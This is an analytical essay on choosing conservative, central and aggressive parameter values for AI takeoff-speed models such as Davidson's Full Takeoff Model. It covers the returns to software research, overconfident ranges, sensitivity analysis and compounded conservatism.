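More recent work mostly puts *r* above 1, without much confidence. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared software progress in several areas of computer science with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that progress has probably been faster, which puts *r* above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives separate estimates of *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below it. The underlying data are also poor, because nobody has a good measure of research effort or its results.

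Newer data on progress itself don't settle the matter. The yearly tripling of software efficiency from 2020 to 2025 is a growth rate of 110%, and it is tempting to raise *r* well above 1.25. But *r* also depends on how fast research grew:

| Growth rate of cumulative research | Growth over one year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.2-fold | 5 |
| 88% | 2.4-fold | 1.25 |
| 137% | 3.9-fold | 0.8 |

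AI funding and staffing grew rapidly during those years, so the first row is probably too low. Choosing between the other rows requires a better count of research effort than anyone has published. That count should include computing power for experiments as well as people, since a laboratory that doubles its researchers without adding chips may not double its output.

A central value of 1.25 is still reasonable on this evidence, but the conservative value of 0.8 looks too close to it. Davidson allowed *r* to be as high as four times his best guess but only about a third below it, and the newer estimates don't justify so much more certainty about the downside. Using the same ratio on both sides would put the conservative value at about 0.3. The probability that *r* is below 1 would then rise from 25% under Davidson's sampling to about 42%, if 0.3 and 5 are the 10th and 90th percentiles of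 a lognormal distribution.

A modeller who borrows someone else's figure for *r* should check whether it includes the penalty for working in parallel. Researchers working at the same time duplicate effort and wait for one another, so doubling their number less than doubles their progress. Some models fold this penalty into *r*, while Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats it as a separate parameter. Historical data show only the combined effect. If the combined figure is 1.25 and the penalty is a factor of one half, *r* by itself must be 2.5. Putting 1.25 into a model that applies the penalty separately counts the penalty twice and makes the takeoff too slow.

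### Ranges that are too narrow

People who state a range for an uncertain number usually make it too narrow. In a classic experiment, published in 1982 as *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that were 98% likely to contain the answers to factual questions. Of 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the ranges, when about 20 should have. Asking another group for "astonishingly" low or high values barely helped, as 38% of the answers still fell outside. Anyone who chooses the ends of a range by asking what would surprise them may therefore make it too narrow.

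Alpert and Raiffa trained one group by showing it its own scores and explaining the problem at length. Its misses fell from 34% to 19%, still far above the target of 2%. Forecasters of AI takeoff have an even harder time learning from their errors, because no one has ever been able to look up the true values of most of their parameters.

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and that people did better when they estimated the low and high ends in separate questions. This supports giving a separate reason for each end of a parameter's range. A modeller who starts from 4 OOMs and moves outwards until the number feels wrong will probably stop too soon.

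In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested another remedy on epidemiologists and ecologists. They first asked each expert for a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, without mentioning any percentage. They then asked how confident the expert was that the range contained the truth. After they adjusted the ranges to a common confidence level of 80%, the ranges contained the right answer 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than earlier studies had found.

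The method suits takeoff models because many published ranges consist of a low value, a high value and a best guess, with no stated confidence level. If a modeller adopts Davidson's 1, 4 and 8 OOMs for the gap and is 60% confident in the range, they can turn it into an 80% range by multiplying the distance from the centre to each end by 80/60. The low end moves from 1 to 0, and the high end from 8 to 9.3. A gap of 0 would mean that AI gets from 20% of tasks to all of them with no extra training computation, and 9.3 is above the upper bound, so the modeller should set both ends just inside the limits. For a parameter spaced by ratio, the modeller applies the same factor to distances between logarithms, so Davidson's 0.8 to 5 for software returns becomes about 0.7 to 7.9.

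Even this probably isn't wide enough. If ranges that should contain the truth 80% of the time contain it only 68% of the time, and errors roughly follow a bell curve, the ranges need to be about 30% wider. The experts in that study were predicting disease rates and animal populations, which they had observed for years, but nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so 30% is better treated as a minimum.

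## Assembling the parameter values into three scenarios

It is better to find out which parameters matter before combining all the slow values into one scenario, all the central values into another and all the fast values into a third. Parameters that barely change the result can stay at their central values in all three scenarios, which leaves readers fewer choices to debate.

### Which parameters to move

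Modellers usually measure each parameter's influence with one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. They run the model once with every parameter at its best guess. Then they run it twice for each parameter, once at its conservative value and once at its aggressive value, keeping the others at their best guesses. Seven parameters therefore need 15 runs. The difference between a parameter's two results measures its influence.

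Davidson applied this method to the FTM and ranked the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed:

1. AGI training requirements
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for researchers working in parallel, or parallelisation penalty
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier it is for AI to automate software and hardware research than the rest of the economy
6. How severely the tasks that still need people hold research back once AI does the others
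7. How far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer

AGI training requirements come first partly because they affect both the width of the gap and the speed of crossing it. Low requirements leave less room for a wide gap. They also make takeoff start earlier, when the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips, so developers can raise that share further. In 2023 Davidson thought they could raise it by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, but he expected that to fall to 1 or 2 by 2030.

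A ranking like this depends on the ranges as well as the model's equations. A parameter can rank near the top because the model responds strongly to it, or because the modeller is so uncertain about it that its range is very wide. Lowering the conservative value for software returns from 0.8 to 0.3, as the previous section suggested, would raise its measured influence without any change to the model. Anyone who uses the FTM with different ranges should therefore redo the ranking. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces a website for running the FTM, describes the site's own parameter analysis as "superficial".

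A small model makes the procedure easier to follow. It extends Davidson's sum of distance divided by speed and leaves out AI's own contribution to research, so its takeoffs last longer than the FTM's. Takeoff ends after T years, when four sources of growth have covered the gap:

gap in OOMs = min(1, 0.31T) + rsT/2.3 + cT/2.3 + 5 log10(1 + 0.05(e^(hT) − 1)/h)

The first term is the rising share of chips used in the largest training run, which adds 0.31 OOMs a year until it has added 1 OOM. The second term is software, where r is the returns to software research and s is the growth rate of cumulative research. In the third term, c is the growth rate of world spending on AI chips.

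The last term is FLOP per dollar. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative research initially grows at 5% a year, and its growth speeds up as annual spending grows at the rate h.

With Davidson's best guesses the answer is 7.6 years, close to his own figure of 8. Moving one parameter at a time across the ranges in the previous section gives:

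| Parameter | Conservative, best-guess and aggressive values | Takeoff at the conservative value (years) | Takeoff at the aggressive value (years) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective FLOP gap | 8, 4, 1 OOMs | 15.5 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.8, 1.25, 5 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Growth of hardware research spending (h) | 8%, 17%, 35% | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Growth of software research (s) | 15%, 25%, 40% | 8.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
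| Growth of chip spending (c) | 10%, 22%, 40% | 8.6 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

The gap matters by far the most. Based on this table, a modeller might keep the three growth rates at their best-guess values in every scenario, since the slow value of each adds only about a year.

### How parameters change each other's effects

Leaving the growth rates at their best-guess values would be a mistake. With a gap of 8 OOMs, software returns of 0.8 and everything else at its best guess, takeoff in the small model lasts 17 years. Moving the three growth rates to their conservative values lengthens it to 29 years. The effect is large because a wide gap takes many years to cross, and the shortfall from slower growth builds up over all of them.

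*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that Davidson's ranking holds the other parameters at their defaults, which is misleading if a parameter's effect depends on their values. It asks for each parameter's average effect across the plausible values of all the others, and for how strongly each pair of parameters interacts.

In one experiment that comes close to the first request, Davidson lowered the median AGI training requirements from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP while the other parameters varied at random, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

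The reviewer also asked for the correlation between each parameter and the takeoff time across many random runs. If spending on software and spending on hardware tend to grow together, both will correlate with short takeoffs even if only one has any effect. Correlations are useful to a forecaster who has just learned the value of one parameter and wants to know what to expect, but the choice of which parameters to move in a scenario should depend on their causal effects.

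Trent Kannegieter observed an interaction involving the third parameter on Davidson's list. Changing the parallelisation penalty matters less under aggressive settings and more under conservative ones. The small model behaves the same way if a harsher penalty halves progress in both software and hardware:

| Set | Takeoff (years) | Takeoff with research progress halved (years) | Increase (years) | Ratio |
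|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-aggressive | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Best guess | 7.6 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| All-conservative | 29.3 | 48.0 | 18.7 | 1.6 |

The same parameter change alters the length of takeoff by more than fifty times as many years in the conservative set as in the aggressive one, but by nearly the same ratio in both. Much of the interaction between parameters therefore comes from measuring takeoff in years, and a modeller can remove most of it by reporting each parameter's effect as a multiple, such as "1.5 times as long".

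Ratios also work better than differences for estimating a combined scenario from single changes. In the small model's aggressive scenario, adding up the five separate reductions gives a takeoff of minus 6 years, which is impossible. Multiplying the five ratios gives 0.4 years, and running all five changes together gives 0.7. In the conservative scenario, adding gives 19 years, multiplying gives 25, and the full run gives 29. Multiplying is a decent check, but it doesn't replace running the changes together.

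Testing the pairs directly takes 84 runs, since seven parameters make 21 pairs and each pair has four combinations of extreme values. That is far fewer than the 10,000 runs Davidson used for his Monte Carlo analysis. Repeating the one-at-a-time analysis from the all-conservative and all-aggressive sets takes fewer still. Any parameter whose ratio differs greatly between the three starting points is worth examining more closely.

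### Deciding which end is aggressive

For most parameters, the aggressive end is obvious. For example, higher returns to software research speed up progress, which shortens takeoff and makes AGI arrive sooner. The exception is the effective FLOP gap, because narrowing it shortens takeoff but delays AGI if AGI training requirements stay fixed.

The FTM's code lengthens this delay because it also uses the gap to set the requirements for the earliest automation. With best-guess inputs, AI can perform 5% of tasks at about 10^30.6 FLOP. If the gap shrinks to 1 OOM and AGI still needs 10^36 FLOP, the requirement for 5% rises to about 10^34.6. The investment boom that follows the "wake up" point at 6% of tasks therefore requires roughly 10,000 times as much effective compute to begin.

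This reversal is easy to forget when comparing scenarios. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* recommended a reminder wherever it might come up, including in any comparison between a more aggressive and a less aggressive scenario. Davidson put one in his footnotes. A better place is the label itself, so that a scenario is "aggressive about takeoff time" or "aggressive about the date of AGI". The directions for the seven parameters are:

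| Change | Effect on takeoff | Effect on the date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower AGI training requirements | Shorter | Earlier |
| Narrower gap, with AGI requirements fixed | Shorter | Later |
| Milder parallelisation penalty | Shorter | Earlier |
| Higher returns to software research | Shorter | Earlier |
| AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy | Shorter | Earlier |
| Weaker bottlenecks from tasks that still need people | Shorter | Earlier |
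| More scope to replace training with thinking time | Shorter if it helps with the last tasks more than the first 20% | Earlier |

The two kinds of aggressive set therefore differ mainly in the gap, which is narrow if the set is aggressive about takeoff and as wide as its training requirements allow if the set is aggressive about the date of AGI.

A modeller can avoid some of the confusion by entering two separate requirements, one for AI that can perform 20% of tasks and one for AGI, instead of the gap between them. There is then no need to remember which requirement stayed fixed when the gap changed. Lowering either requirement brings AGI forward. Lowering the AGI requirement shortens takeoff, while lowering the 20% requirement lengthens it by making it start sooner.

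In the FTM, this approach has the unintended effect that raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easy ones. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they had thought, and changes nothing else. They raise the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and keep the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32, which widens the gap between them to 7 OOMs. The code then lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, and the investment boom arrives earlier. They would have to edit the code to avoid this.

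Modelers can also choose outcomes other than takeoff time and the date of AGI. The *Takeoff speeds report* also measures takeoff by AI's impact, as the time between world output growing at 5% a year and at 20% a year. It discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition too, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

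A set of parameter values that is aggressive about capabilities can be conservative on either of these measures. If regulation keeps advanced AI out of most industries and governments take several decades to relax the rules, the economic takeoff will be slow no matter how quickly AI improves. A model of economic impact would therefore need conservative and aggressive values for regulation. In a model of capabilities, regulation matters mainly through its effect on investment and on the use of AI in research.

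Delays between developing and deploying AI can either slow takeoff or speed it up. Davidson notes that delays slow takeoff by postponing the help that early systems give to research. But if weaker systems face longer delays than stronger ones, takeoff can become faster, because the early systems reach the market late and the later ones catch up with them. When the direction is unclear, the modeller should run the model with both values and see which one shortens takeoff.

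### Moving parameters together

Building a plausible scenario often means changing several parameters together. For instance, high AGI training requirements tend to come with a wide gap, so Davidson changed both in a comparison with Cotra's biological anchors report. The third column below follows from the first two.

| AGI training requirements (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Requirement for 20% of tasks (FLOP) | Transformative AI in Cotra's model | Full automation in the FTM |
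|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 10^30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 10^32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 10^33 | 2062 | 2050 |

The last row of Davidson's original table lists the difference between the models as 8 years, but the dates are 12 years apart, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. The FTM forecasts full automation, a higher bar than the transformative AI that Cotra's model forecasts, so it is faster than Cotra's model by more than the difference in dates.

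AGI training requirements rise by a factor of a million from the first row to the last, but full automation in the FTM comes only 12 years later. This is partly because the last row has a wider gap between the compute needed for AGI and the compute needed for AI that can perform 20% of tasks. AGI needs 1,000 times more compute than in the middle row, but the 20% AI needs only 10 times more, so it arrives fairly soon and helps with the rest of the research. If the gap had stayed at 4 OOMs, the 20% requirement would have been 10^35 and full automation would have come after 2050.

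High requirements and a wide gap both lengthen takeoff, so raising or lowering them together spreads the takeoff times further apart while bringing the AGI dates closer together. Someone who saw only the AGI dates could conclude that these two inputs don't matter much.

The table lists changes to only two inputs, so its three rows aren't complete scenarios. Davidson's full report discusses scenarios in which the parameters take their conservative and aggressive values, but his summary gives a takeoff time only for the best-guess set. In the small model, takeoff takes 29 years with the all-conservative set and about eight months with the all-aggressive set. AI's help with research would shorten both times. Both sets are very improbable, for reasons the next section explains.

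Some combinations of parameter values are impossible. For example, a gap of 8 OOMs can't go with AGI requirements of 10^30 FLOP, because it would exceed the distance from existing AI to AGI. In his simulations, Davidson redrew the other parameters whenever they implied that existing AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development. Sets of values chosen by hand need the same test, but those limits describe the AI of early 2023, so a modeller working now has to replace them with current estimates.

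### Checking the best-guess set

The central scenario needs checking too, because a series of cautious choices can pull it away from the centre. Davidson reports that most measurements in particular fields show software efficiency doubling every one to two years. His best guess assumes a doubling time of 2.5 years for AGI, which he called conservative. He estimated that a more aggressive choice would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

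Davidson's best-guess dates also leave out the last parameter on his list, replacing training with thinking time. Generating many attempts and picking the best can often improve an AI system's answers. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which producing 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. An AI system trained with a tenth of the compute that AGI needs might therefore match AGI if it had 100 times as much thinking time.

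Davidson estimated that there would be plenty of computing power for this technique, enough to run around ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained the first. He thought it could cut the size of the necessary training run by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and including it made AGI arrive about five years earlier. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* rated leaving it out of the default settings as a severe problem.

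Leaving out a feature amounts to giving it the most conservative possible value. Here the omission made the best guess slower, and so did Davidson's halving of the measured returns to software research. Either choice could be defended as caution, but caution belongs in the conservative scenario. In the small model, undoing the halving raises the returns from 1.25 to 2.5 and shortens the central takeoff from 7.6 years to 5.8.

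To test for this, the modeller can mark each best-guess value they chose out of caution. If they all shift the result in the same direction, the scenario isn't central. The modeller can fix this by replacing those values with real medians, even if the scenario then looks less respectable.

### Preset cases in other models

Epoch AI also published three ready-made scenarios, called median, aggressive and conservative, in its six-input model of how many AI systems will exceed various thresholds of training compute. This isn't a takeoff model, but its labels raise the same questions. The median scenario continues recent trends, so its assumptions are clear, but the actual number of systems may not be equally likely to fall above or below its projection. The aggressive and conservative scenarios represent "plausible extremes", a phrase that doesn't specify their percentiles.

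Many later models let users build their own scenarios. The website for *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, has five main sliders for the most influential parameters, and checkboxes in the advanced settings that switch off whole features of the model. Giving the most influential parameters the main sliders is a sensible way to apply a sensitivity analysis, because a visitor can build a rough scenario from five numbers, though it is just as easy to choose values that are inconsistent with each other.

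Some models have conservative assumptions built into their structure, so changing the parameter values cannot remove them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately makes three such assumptions. One is that AI never automates all of AI research and only gets closer and closer to doing so. Another is that the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete does not shrink, although many forecasters expect it to.

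A scenario could use the aggressive value for every adjustable input in such a model and still be conservative in these respects. The headline date of about 2032 is therefore the central result of a conservative model, and it would be wrong to compare it directly with the best-guess result of a model that isn't conservative in the same way. METR presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not as a takeoff model. It also says that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if AI with superhuman research judgement made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

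### Documenting a set

Other people can check or reuse three scenarios only if they can reproduce them. A good record answers these questions:

- What outcome is the set aggressive or conservative about? The record should give the start and end points, such as the years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, and say whether they concern capabilities or economic impact.
- What is the value of every parameter, including the ones that stayed at their best guesses? For the effective FLOP gap, the record should also say which requirement stayed fixed when the gap changed.
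- What are the units? Davidson's report measures AGI training requirements with 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI refers to 2022 FLOP on the model's website. If software efficiency tripled in each of those two years, 10^36 FLOP on the first scale is only about 10^35 on the second.
- Why did the modeller choose each end of each range, and how much probability lies beyond it?
- Which features were switched on, and which cautious or bold assumptions are part of the equations?
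- Which version of the model produced the results? *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, from a development copy of the FTM website, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045. Davidson gives 2.9 years and 2043 in his summary. Revisions can matter more than new data. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, improvements to the model moved its authors' median date for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, a bigger change than the one they made in response to new evidence.
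- What does the set imply about AI that already exists? A scenario in which present systems could do far more, or far less, than they really can is wrong from the start.
- What are the takeoff time and the AGI date in each scenario? Reporting both makes it obvious when an assumption speeds up one and delays the other.
- What should happen in the next year or two if the scenario is right? The reviewer of Davidson's report asked for the earliest predictions that were both surprising and testable, and suggested looking for some around 2027.

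## Why setting every parameter to its extreme is improbable

Each value in an all-aggressive or all-conservative set may be reasonable by itself, but the whole set can be right only if the modeller's best guesses were all wrong in the same direction. That quickly becomes improbable as the number of parameters grows.

### Five multipliers

Suppose takeoff time is 5 years multiplied by five uncertain factors:

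takeoff time = 5 years × m1 × m2 × m3 × m4 × m5

Each factor follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each has a median of 1, a 10% chance of being below 0.5 and a 10% chance of being above 2. The factors are independent, so learning that one is low gives no information about the others. They don't stand for particular parameters of the FTM.

With all five factors at 0.5, takeoff lasts 5/32 of a year, or 0.16 years, which is about eight weeks. With all five at 2, it lasts 160 years. Each factor has an 80% chance of lying between its two values, but takeoff has a 99.6% chance of lasting between 0.16 and 160 years. The 80% range for takeoff, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, is about 1.1 to 23.6 years.

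There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five factors falls outside its own range. But when one factor comes out very low, the others are usually middling or high and offset some of its effect. The outer sets remove this offset because they put every factor at the extreme that pushes the result the same way.

### Two different probabilities

Someone who asks how likely the all-aggressive set is could mean either of two things.

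The probability of the all-fast set could mean the chance that all five factors are at or beyond their fast values, which is 0.1 multiplied by itself five times, or 1 in 100,000. It could also mean the chance that takeoff is at least as short as the set's 0.16 years, by any combination of factors. That chance is about 0.2%, or 1 in 480, which is roughly 200 times as likely because many other combinations are just as fast. For example, factors of 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.65 also give 0.16 years, although the last two don't reach their fast value of 0.5.

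The 0.2% comes from adding up logarithms:

1. On a bell curve, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the middle. For each factor's logarithm, then, the distance from 1 down to 0.5 is 1.28 standard deviations.
2. The all-aggressive set moves all five logarithms down by that distance, which makes 5 × 1.28 = 6.4 of one factor's standard deviations.
3. When independent lognormal quantities are multiplied, the result is also lognormal, and the variances of the logarithms add, as QuantEcon's *Fault Tree Uncertainties* sets out. Five equal variances make the variance of the total five times as large, so its standard deviation is only √5, or 2.24, times as large.
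4. Dividing 5 × 1.28 by √5 gives 1.28 × √5 = 2.87. The all-aggressive result is therefore 2.87 standard deviations below the median, and a bell curve has about 0.2% of its area beyond that point.

The same steps give the true 80% range, which runs from 5 years divided by 4.7 (2 to the power √5) to 5 years multiplied by 4.7. The outer sets give 5 years divided and multiplied by 32 (2 to the power 5).

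The difference grows with the number of factors:

| Number of factors | Chance that all are at or beyond their fast values | Chance that takeoff is as short as in the all-aggressive set | Takeoff in the all-aggressive set (years) | True 10th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 29 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 76 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
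| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,900 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

Which probability matters depends on how someone uses the scenario. The first applies if a plan relies on the scenario's details, such as cheap training together with a boom in chip spending. If the plan only has to work for an eight-week takeoff, the second applies.

The second probability also depends on how likely values outside each range are. If no factor could fall below 0.5 or rise above 2, no combination could be faster than the all-aggressive set, and both probabilities would be practically zero. Davidson's sampling sets such limits on every parameter except AGI training requirements.

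### When one parameter matters most

In the example, all five factors have equal influence, which is unusual. Suppose instead that the first factor has four times as much influence on a log scale as each of the others. The formula then has m1 to the fourth power, so halving m1 divides takeoff time by 16.

The general rule for independent factors with the same range is:

distance from the median = 1.28 × (sum of the weights) ÷ √(sum of the squared weights)

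If the weights are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, they sum to 8 and their squares sum to 20, so the distance is 1.28 × 8/√20 = 2.29 standard deviations. The chance of a takeoff as short as in the all-aggressive set rises from 0.2% with equal weights to about 1.1%. The chance that all five factors are at or beyond their fast values is still 1 in 100,000, because the weights don't affect it.

The small model in the previous section was even more lopsided. Moving the effective FLOP gap to its conservative value roughly doubled takeoff time, while moving each of the other four parameters lengthened it by about an eighth. Weights of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 would roughly match those ratios and give a probability of about 2%, though this figure is only a rough guide because the model isn't a pure product. If a single factor determined the result, the probability would be the same as for that factor alone, 10%.

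The FTM has many more parameters. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists sixteen main ones and fifty "additional" ones. If sixteen independent parameters mattered equally, only about one case in seven million would be as fast as the all-aggressive set. Since a few of them matter far more than the rest, the real probability should be much higher.

In the same review, the reviewer looked for settings on the FTM website that would remove the sudden acceleration in hardware and software progress. Two parameters could do it at extreme values: the parallelisation penalty and the strength of the bottleneck from work that AI can't do. But the website's "conservative" preset also removed the acceleration, even after he reset those two to normal. He found no other obvious cause, and most single changes only moved the curve earlier or later. The most likely explanation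 is that several modestly slow settings added up, though he didn't test this.

### Compounded conservatism

People who assess the risks of toxic chemicals encountered this problem long before AI forecasters did. To estimate someone's exposure, they might multiply the concentration of a chemical in drinking water by the amount the person drinks and the number of years they drink it. If the assessors cautiously choose a high value for each, the resulting estimate is far more extreme than any of the individual values.

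*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the effect in percentiles. If a risk is the product of independent inputs, setting each input at a high percentile puts the estimated risk at an even higher one. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen for them. In the invented example, setting five inputs at their 90th percentiles puts the result at the 99.8th. Setting them at the 95th would put it at about the 99.99th, and even the 75th would put it at about the 93rd.

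In *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Cullen (1994) compares two measures of the effect. The first is the percentile of the final result, as above. The second is the all-conservative result divided by the value at the matching percentile of the simulated results, which in the example is 160 years divided by 23.6 years, or 6.8. Both are useful because a scenario can be at a very high percentile without being far from the 90th percentile in years. Cullen applied the measures to simple products and to five simulations from the literature, and found the effect dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

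Compounding cautious assumptions can make a policy stricter than intended. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (Burmaster and Harris, 1993) criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over Superfund, its programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The agency had decided that no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its target. But it instructed assessors to combine so many cautious assumptions that the resulting clean-ups would protect people far more than that decision required. Burmaster and Harris accepted that the agency could choose how cautious to be, but objected that its guidance amounted to a stricter choice without saying so.

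A single assumption can also be too cautious. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* describes how the EPA reconsidered some of its risk estimates, including those for arsenic and dioxin. All the revisions the agency had proposed by then lowered the estimated risk, generally by about a factor of 10. That is more than the factor of 6.8 from compounding five inputs in the example, so checking individual values can matter as much as checking how they combine.

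The comparison with takeoff models has two limits. Chemical assessors use "conservative" for assumptions that make the danger look greater, while takeoff modelers use it for assumptions that make takeoff slower, so an engineer who asks for the conservative case may want the all-aggressive set. Also, the EPA's 5 to 10% is a share of people, which a survey could in principle check, while the 0.2% in the takeoff example is a degree of belief about something that will happen once.

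### An argument against decades-long takeoff

Multiplying probabilities treats all parameters alike, whatever they stand for. Davidson also has an argument about what a very slow takeoff would involve. He thinks it is hard to believe all three of these claims at once:

1. AI systems short of AGI will have a huge economic impact, in the tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars a year.
2. AGI doesn't need an extremely large amount of training computation.
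3. Decades will pass between those systems and AGI.

According to the argument, if the first claim is true, investment in AI rises greatly and AI systems speed up research, so the largest training run grows quickly. If the second claim is also true, that growth leads to AGI within about ten years, which contradicts the third claim. Someone who expects takeoff to last decades therefore has to give up one of the first two claims or reject a step in the argument.

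The link from impact to investment looks strong. When Davidson wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. One per cent of a $10 trillion impact would be $100 billion, so developers and investors could justify spending much more even if they expected to capture only a small share of the gains.

The weak point is the difference between what AI could do and what people use it for. If regulation or distrust keeps it out of most workplaces, AI could pass the 20% milestone without earning the revenue meant to pay for the next stage. Davidson replies that AI research and chip production should have shorter delays than other industries, because they don't deal with the public and so face fewer rules and less backlash. His reply is a better reason to expect AI to help with research than to expect it to earn the revenue.

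More investment doesn't automatically produce training runs with more effective compute. In his own strongest case for slow takeoff, Davidson points out that chip factories are very hard to expand, that new researchers take years to become useful, and that easy gains in hardware may be running out. A shortage of good training data, which the FTM leaves out, could also slow progress. Recent experience supports the link between investment and effective compute, which grew much faster from 2020 to 2025 than his inputs implied. But that growth started from small budgets, and another tenfold rise in spending is harder once budgets are enormous.

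The link from larger training runs to AGI depends heavily on the effective FLOP gap. If the gap is 4 OOMs, a 20-year takeoff requires effective compute to grow by only 0.2 OOMs (about 1.6-fold) a year, a severe slowdown from the more than 1 OOM a year of 2020 to 2025. If the gap is 8 OOMs, it requires 0.4 OOMs a year, which is the rate that Davidson's simple sum settles at when AI doesn't help with research. The gap can be that wide even if AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, his best guess. So when the gap is wide, rising investment rules out a 20-year takeoff only if AI also speeds up research substantially.

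There is some historical evidence on the other side. Davidson cites the research group AI Impacts, which found that machines took decades to get from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and checkers. If mastering a board game took that long, it seems odd to expect AI to cover most paid work in under ten years. Davidson's explanations are that investment in those programs grew more slowly and that the programs didn't help to build their successors. He also notes that the comparison includes amateurs, while takeoff concerns paid work, and that AI crossed the range of professional players much faster. These are good reasons not to apply the history directly, but he still calls the question very important to investigate further.

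The FTM's simulations give some support to the argument that a takeoff lasting decades is less likely if AGI is easier to train. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page for the model, gives a takeoff of 12.5 years at the 90th percentile and 28 years at the 99th. When Davidson lowered the median training requirements to about 10^31 FLOP, those figures fell to 6.1 and 20 years. But the simulations aren't independent evidence, because the model's equations already include the assumptions that investment jumps and that AI speeds up research.

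They also leave out some of the slowest cases. The takeoff times cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100, which is 89% of runs according to the *Monte Carlo analysis* page. Some of the other 11% may have had a short takeoff that started late, but others were probably still in the middle of a long one. If all of them had takeoffs longer than 12.5 years, about 20% of runs would exceed that length instead of 10%.

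After adjusting for things the model omits, Davidson put a 10% chance on takeoff lasting more than 20 years. This is consistent with the argument, since the 10% can include worlds where AGI is extremely hard to train. It also suggests that "hard to maintain" means a 20-year takeoff is unlikely, though worth planning for. But the model gives little support for the 160 years from the invented all-conservative set.

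By the same argument, an all-conservative set contains two slow values that work against each other. With AGI training requirements fixed, a wide gap brings the investment boom forward, yet the set pairs the wide gap with slow growth in spending. The combination may therefore be even less likely than it would be if the two values were independent.

### Reasons to keep the outer sets

Other parameters do tend to move together, which is the main objection to multiplying their probabilities. A shared cause, such as a race between governments, could raise spending on chips, hardware research and software research at once. The three correlations that Davidson considers most important all make joint extremes more likely. First, he expects high AGI training requirements to go with a wide gap. Second, if investment grows quickly in one area of AI, he expects it to grow quickly in the others. Third,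 he expects investment to grow faster if AGI needs little computation, because investment would then start from a lower base.

If all five factors in the invented example always moved together, the chance of all five being aggressive would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100,000. Real parameters fall between moving in lockstep and being fully independent.

The chosen values may also be less extreme than the modeller thinks. Suppose each fast value in the example is really the 20th percentile, not the 10th. The chance that all five factors reach their fast values then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000, and the chance of a takeoff as short as in the all-aggressive set rises from 0.2% to 3%. In the Speirs-Bridge study, experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. If the experts missed equally often on both sides, the ends of their ranges were really at about the 16th and 84th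 percentiles. Even with ends like those, the chance of such a short takeoff would be about 1.3%, six times what the modeller intended.

Davidson's best guess was that the world would "wake up" to AI's economic potential around 2034, but *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* called that "way too conservative" in 2023. A modeller who had treated a wake-up in the late 2020s as an aggressive assumption would have put the range in the wrong place.

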